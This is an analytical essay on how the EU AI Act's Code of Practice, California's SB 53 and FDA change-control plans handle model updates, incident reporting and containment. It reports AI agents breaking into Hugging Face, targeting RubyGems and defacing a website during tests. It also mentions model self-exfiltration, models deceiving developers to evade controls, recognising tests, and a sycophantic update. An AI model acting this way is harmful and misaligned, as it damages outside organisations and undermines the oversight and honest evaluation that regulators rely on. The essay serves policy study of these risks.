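Suppose a developer that has signed the Code releases a model on 1 January, after a full assessment, and updates it three times by the end of June.

| Update | What changes | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The model's tone becomes calmer, and its test scores stay the same | Run lighter tests if the update falls on a trigger point. No new Model Report |
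| 1 April | The model can now browse the web and work alone for hours | Finish a full assessment and update the Model Report before customers get the change. Send the report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it |
| 1 June | Further training makes the model much better at finding security holes | Do the same as in April. If the model comes too close to the next cybersecurity tier, hold the update back, add safeguards and assess it again |

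The April update requires a full assessment even though the model itself is no more capable, because new tools are a reason to reassess under the Code. In June, the developer can reuse its April chemistry results if the extra training did not affect them.

February is the doubtful case. The developer decides whether a change is material, and OpenAI would probably have put in this row the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because the automated test results looked good. But the update changed how the model treated people making important decisions, and the Code counts changes in a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. A developer that has no test for a tendency can miss such a change and honestly report that nothing material has changed.

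Another rule is meant to catch small changes that accumulate. Developers must send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away. In the example, the six-month period restarts with the June report. But a company that releases a main model every 58 days will release three more in that time, and the first may no longer be among its most capable. The rule therefore has the least effect on developers that release models most often, even though they may keep the older model in service for a year or more.

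### When a developer must report an incident

The Code sets deadlines for a first report, which run from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
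| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer sends an update at least every four weeks while the incident continues and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

These deadlines are short, but a developer that monitors its models poorly gets more time because it learns of its involvement later. OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on 9 July 2026, and its investigators traced the break-in to the company's models on 20 July. A five-day deadline starting then would have ended on 25 July, 16 days after the attack began.

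OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. In September, outside security researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online store of software components, in May. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI had also not reported that its agents had turned a German-language website into a message board.

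OpenAI may have been within its rights, because the Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but, as Euractiv notes, is not entirely clear about how serious they have to be. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If RubyGems was only a near miss, the Code would treat it as a reason for OpenAI to reassess the model but would not require a report within five days. Regulators would then hear about such events late or from someone else, although near misses offer lessons without the harm of a serious incident.

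### The research exemption

Both incidents happened before any decision to release the main model involved, and it isn't clear that the Act applies at that stage. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines two exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. If these exemptions cover the tests in which the model broke into Hugging Face, the Act would regulate the model's sale but not those tests.

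According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission reads the Act more broadly and says developers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55's reference to "development" supports this reading. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. Gori also said that experts disagree about how far the AI Office can act against a model that a company is still testing.

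These categories are hard to apply to the Hugging Face case. The exemptions best fit the unreleased research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol went on public sale the day the attack began. The test used a version of Sol with weakened refusals, though the Code treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. A lawyer could therefore argue that the Act covered some of the agents in the attack and not others.

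Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data. OpenAI's agents ended up in the real world, but the company had not planned to test them there, and a court could decide either way on whether this counted as real-world testing.

Everyday use inside a company is easier to bring under the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Models used purely for internal processes are exempt, unless they pose systemic risk. A coding assistant that all of a company's engineers use would seem to count as a system put into service. However, the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU, so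 an American company might avoid the rule by keeping the assistant out of its European offices.

Responsible AI principles ask developers to test for dangerous abilities before release. Developers might run fewer experiments if each one required a full assessment, which is a good reason to exempt research. But a duty to contain and monitor a test would not stop anyone from running it. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that he wanted clearer rules, backed by fines, to discourage irresponsible companies, instead of a ban on research. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested that regulators could restrict models' internet access until developers had fixed their safety problems, which would have addressed the July accident directly.

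### The Commission's first inquiries

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, and to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

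In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not name the companies but said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, including whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of, as well as outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

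Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that officials wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On that theory, the Commission would not have to treat the escaped models as products.

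In the 136 days between OpenAI's disclosure of its part in the attack and 4 December, Anthropic released two main models and OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI had also deactivated the research model, so an order to withdraw it would achieve nothing. Pandit made a similar point to Soares when he said that developers can tell regulators they have shut a model down and are now using a different one. At this pace, the Commission will have more effect by correcting how a company contains and monitors its models, because those procedures carry over to the next model.

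### SB 53

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. It deals with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

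| What a large developer produces | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, with its thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors | The public | Reviewed every year; important changes published with reasons within 30 days |
| Transparency report, including summaries of its risk assessments | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Report of a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovering it; if people are in imminent danger, a warning to an appropriate authority within 24 hours |
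| Summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |

SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about internal use. Pistillo quotes its requirement that large developers assess and manage catastrophic risk from "the internal use of" their frontier models, which covers even models that are never released. A developer that releases a main model every 58 days would send the state about two risk summaries for every three models, so staff could use a new model for weeks before the state learned of its risks.

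California requires companies to report fewer incidents than the EU does. As the legislature passed it, SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face break-in did neither, and it probably cost far less than $1 billion. It might still count if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but that category excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could therefore have had to report the attack to the EU within five days without having to report it to California.

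*Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, appeared in November 2026, ten months after SB 53 took effect. Lead writer Scott Singer and his colleagues value the law mainly as a source of evidence. California trusts companies to design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise, and it requires them to disclose enough for public bodies to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

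Checking is the less developed half of the system. Singer and his colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They write that the system still depends on decisions about which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They call SB 53 a critical first step. These writers know the subject well, but not all of them are outsiders. Since finishing their work, one has joined the state office that receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

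### Whether the laws freeze old methods

Critics of early regulation worry that legislators will write today's methods into law and that developers will have to keep using those methods after they stop working. Singer and his colleagues call the timing of regulation an evidence dilemma, because acting too soon can entrench ineffective policies while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. Ziosi and colleagues partly support the critics, pointing out that most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems before frontier models existed, and that the technology changes too quickly for a stable scientific consensus.

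The EU has already had this problem with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover AI for uses such as hiring and lending. These rules rely on detailed technical standards that were not ready in time. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and gave AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about eight main models in 16 months. The duties on frontier models went ahead on schedule.

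Those duties are less likely to become outdated because they prescribe few particular tests. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods, which it defines as going beyond best practice, and it allows alternatives that work at least as well. Signatories must review their frameworks every year, or sooner if their methods, models or incidents warrant it. California's law likewise requires developers to describe their own methods and explain any important changes. But the duties are vague enough that a developer can't be certain what the state of the art will require next year, and a regulator that wants to fine a company must first show what it should have done.

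The definitions in both laws have become outdated faster than the methods. The EU AI Act is built around placing products on the market, and California's law ties loss of control to death or injury. Neither definition fits an unreleased model that breaks into another company's systems during a test. Lawmakers can update the definitions, but this will usually take longer than it takes a developer to produce another model.

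### Who sets the thresholds

The opposite complaint is that the laws are too flexible, because each developer decides how much risk is acceptable. Signatories to the Code define their own risk tiers and safety margins, and developers covered by SB 53 write their own frameworks. Two companies could find the same risk, make different decisions about it, and both comply. Neither law sets a numerical limit like those in aviation.

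Singer and his colleagues would reply that companies know their own models best and that officials can check the companies' claims. The Code also restricts the choice somewhat, because tiers must be measurable and the developer must justify them to the AI Office, which sees the unredacted framework. Following the Code does not prove that a company has complied with the Act, so the Commission could still conclude that a threshold was too lax.

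California has less power to do this because it can mostly hold companies only to their own written commitments. A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it can weaken the framework by publishing a new version with its reasons. Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause in the same way. The penalty is also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the full duties, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue, while the EU's maximum is at least 3 per cent. California's maximum per violation does not rise with a company's revenue.

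Even the EU's larger fines depend on officials being willing to overrule a developer's judgement about its risks. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, whom Soares quotes, says information requests are a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. If the Commission opens investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, it will have to decide whether their precautions were good enough by a standard other than the companies' own.

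## Pre-approved updates to AI medical devices

Under the EU and Californian laws, developers judge their own risks and officials check afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorize many medical devices before they can be sold. When it authorizes an AI device, it can also approve a set of future updates, provided each update passes tests set out in advance.

### Why one approval was not enough

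A manufacturer must normally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This works well for a hip implant, which may stay the same for years. But machine-learning software improves when engineers retrain it on new data, and retraining can alter any of its results. A company that retrained its software every quarter might have to submit four applications a year.

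*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on European law, reports that the paperwork and cost of new assessments for updates often lead companies to sell AI devices with a model that never changes. But a fixed model gradually becomes less accurate as patients, medical practice and equipment change. The Wildavskys' complaint that supporters of precaution treat the alternative to taking a risk as harmless is valid here, because blocking updates can also hurt patients.

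A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the FDA, describing future changes to the device and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as the device keeps its intended use. The FDA proposed this approach in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

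The FDA's current advice for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, reissued in August 2025. FDA officials Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025) told manufacturers in a webinar on the previous edition that these plans are optional. The recommendations aren't binding, but under the law behind them, departing from an approved plan generally makes a device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop the sales.

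### The three parts of a plan

The FDA illustrates its advice with hypothetical devices. One is intensive-care software that monitors signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out | For the patient monitor |
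|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it should achieve | Retrain on more data to cut false alarms, while sensitivity (the share of real emergencies detected) stays within a set margin of the original device's |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release | Keep test data away from the engineers who retrain the model, test the new version against fixed pass marks, then update the label and tell users |
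| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together, and how the tests control the risks | Weigh fewer needless alarms against the danger of missing emergencies, especially in one group of patients |

The FDA does not work out an impact assessment for the monitor, so the last row applies its general instructions. The FDA also leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original software detects 90 per cent of emergencies and the plan allows a margin of 2 percentage points, which sets the limit at 88 per cent. In a test, the retrained version detects 895 of 1,000 emergencies, or 89.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends down to 87.6 per cent, so the manufacturer hasn't shown that the update is acceptable. If the software had detected the same share in a larger test, 3,580 of 4,000 emergencies, the interval would have extended down only to 88.5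 per cent and the update would have passed.

If the update also cuts false alarms significantly, the manufacturer can release it and record the change. If the update fails the test, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the old version. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each update with both the previous version and the original device. The comparison with the original matters more over time, because small losses can add up. If each update could be 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90 to 80 per cent. Applying the same 2-point limit against the original keeps sensitivity at 88 per cent or above. The EU's Code of Practice for frontier models lacks this protection.

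### Changes that need a new application

The FDA generally considers three kinds of change suitable for a plan. A manufacturer can retrain the device on the same kind of data to improve its performance, let it accept data from new sources such as another make of scanner, or adapt it to a particular group within the original patient population. Updates may be automatic, though the FDA suggests setting clear boundaries for those that are.

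In another version of the monitor example, the retrained software detects as many emergencies as before, with the same rate of false alarms, but unexpectedly it can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but it has to apply again, even though the software failed no test. The plan includes no method for testing predictions, so nobody has agreed on what would count as good evidence for the new ability.

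A manufacturer can also make a change it planned and still have to apply again. In the FDA's ventilator example, a company retrains its software for a group of patients named in the plan, but must apply again because it has to use a different standard from the planned one for deciding what the right answer is. In a third example, software helps doctors assess skin lesions. The plan covers running it on more smartphones with suitable cameras, but not a version for patients to use themselves, because that brings risks the plan doesn't address.

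*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

### Evidence from real devices

The FDA's guidance gives no total for authorised plans. The agency recommends that manufacturers mention them in labels and public summaries, so outsiders can look up individual devices. But a count would show only how many companies have permission to make updates, and they don't have to make any. In August 2026 an international forum of device regulators finalised principles for adopting such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

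*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The FDA had authorised a plan for updates along with the original device. The plan required the new version to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The plan also called for checking that the update performed no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

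Fibresolve uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, so using one doesn't by itself rule out a plan for pre-approved updates. Fibresolve diagnoses only one disease, which makes it much easier to test than a chatbot.

One update shows that a company can follow the procedure. Researchers would have to compare similar devices with and without plans to learn whether plans make devices safer or bring improvements to patients sooner. Plans may also save only limited time. According to the article on European law, they cover only changes that a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and anticipating changes is often impossible for innovative devices.

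### What a frontier model lacks

The patient monitor performs one task, doctors can find out whether it was right, and its manufacturer can describe an update before making it. A general-purpose model performs many tasks, only some of which have measurable right answers, and its developer can describe the next round of training but not all the abilities that will result.

It is hard to say which changes fall outside a model's intended use when it doesn't have one. A developer could list forbidden uses instead, but would still have to deal with unexpected abilities. The monitor's manufacturer can keep predictions off the screen until the FDA has reviewed them, but users of a chatbot can ask for anything the model is able to do, whether or not the developer has advertised it. A plan for a frontier model would therefore have to require a new assessment as soon as the developer found a significant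 new ability, and the developer would have to search for such abilities.

The lack of a right answer is just as serious. Hospital records show whether a patient became unstable, and automatic tests show whether a program runs, but advice about leaving a job has no comparable check. The flattering update to GPT-4o would have passed OpenAI's tests even if a regulator had approved those tests in advance.

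Plans also suit small updates much better than new models. Paulsen and colleagues explain that a plan applies only to the version of the device that the FDA authorised alongside it. At Anthropic's pace of model releases in 2026, a developer would probably need a new plan about every two months. Regulators would have to review plans very quickly for this to be worthwhile, although a plan could remain useful while the older model stayed in service.

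### What could still apply

A model's safeguards are probably the best candidates for pre-approved updates. A classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons has a single task, and experts can label a set of requests as dangerous or harmless. Its developer faces the same choice as the monitor's manufacturer, since a more sensitive classifier catches more real threats but raises more false alarms. Under a plan, Anthropic would have had to decide, before adjusting Fable 5's safeguards, how much detection it could give up to reduce false alarms.

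Unlike a medical monitor, a classifier faces attackers who try to fool it, so the developer would need fresh attacks for each test. A margin of 2 percentage points would also be far too generous if one missed request could contribute to a catastrophe.

Other parts of the method could apply to the model itself:

| Part of the method | How a frontier developer could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
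| Tests and pass marks fixed beforehand | Check each update for dangerous abilities and for known faults such as sycophancy | Misses faults nobody has thought of, and the model may recognise the tests |
| Comparison with the original | Compare each update with the last model that had a full outside assessment | Old scores are little help in judging a completely new ability |
| Limits on change | Allow changes to tone or speed, but require a full assessment for new tools or much higher scores | A small change in training can have large effects on behaviour |
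| No release after a failed test | Keep the current version in use | Needs someone with the power to enforce it |
| Rollback | Restore the previous version if monitoring finds a fault | Impossible for downloaded models, and doesn't undo harm |

The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for rolling back an update, but only where applicable. Rollback would have to be a firm requirement for frontier models, because their tests are less reliable than those for medical devices. Developers can roll back models that run on their own computers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

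Used this way, a plan could help a developer meet several of the conditions for coexistence, especially current evidence and the authority to stop. The EU has a limited version of this idea in the AI Act, which exempts changes that the provider specified at a high-risk system's first assessment. However, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be.

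A pre-approved plan would do little about danger during development. The FDA uses these plans to control which versions of a device reach patients, while the manufacturer can retrain and test in its own laboratory. This is reasonable for a patient monitor, because testing it poses little risk outside the laboratory. But OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, so a frontier developer would need separate rules for containment and monitoring.

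### Devices built on large language models

The FDA has not yet decided how to assess medical devices that use generative AI, such as large language models. No device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way as of September 2026, according to MedTech Dive. In August the FDA (2026) requested comments on a discussion paper, warning that these devices may bring unique risks. The paper contains 26 questions and proposes no policy change, as the consultancy Innolitics explains in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

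The FDA faces some of the difficulties that make plans hard to use for frontier models. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists several. Users can type anything, one device may perform many tasks, and similar questions can produce different answers. The device may also change when another company updates the underlying model, and the manufacturer may have had no chance to describe that update in a plan.

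A manufacturer could keep using one version of the underlying model only while the supplier offers it, which may be as little as a year for Fable 5. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, a summary by the law firm Katten, adds that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own.

The FDA suggests basing its requirements on how much a device matters to a patient's care and how independently it acts. Software that explains a medical term would then need much less evidence than software that adjusts a patient's drugs by itself. The agency would judge a particular medical use of a general-purpose model, which would give the review some of the narrow focus that the model lacks.

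The FDA also proposes a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors. The manufacturer would first run benchmark tests on a device outside the clinic, then confirm its performance with clinical evidence. This may suit general-purpose models better than a list of planned changes, since medical schools also have to judge people who will meet cases nobody listed in advance. But examiners can usually assume that a doctor who handles difficult cases well will manage easy ones. Language models are less predictable, so a good score on a sample of cases is weaker evidence that they will handle the rest well.

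Developers of the underlying models could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information to help it examine them. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), compares this to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA what is in its capsules without telling the drug company that uses them. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that submitting this information would not authorise the model for any medical use. Device manufacturers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves, even if they couldn't see what the model's developer had told the FDA.

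By November the agency had received more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.
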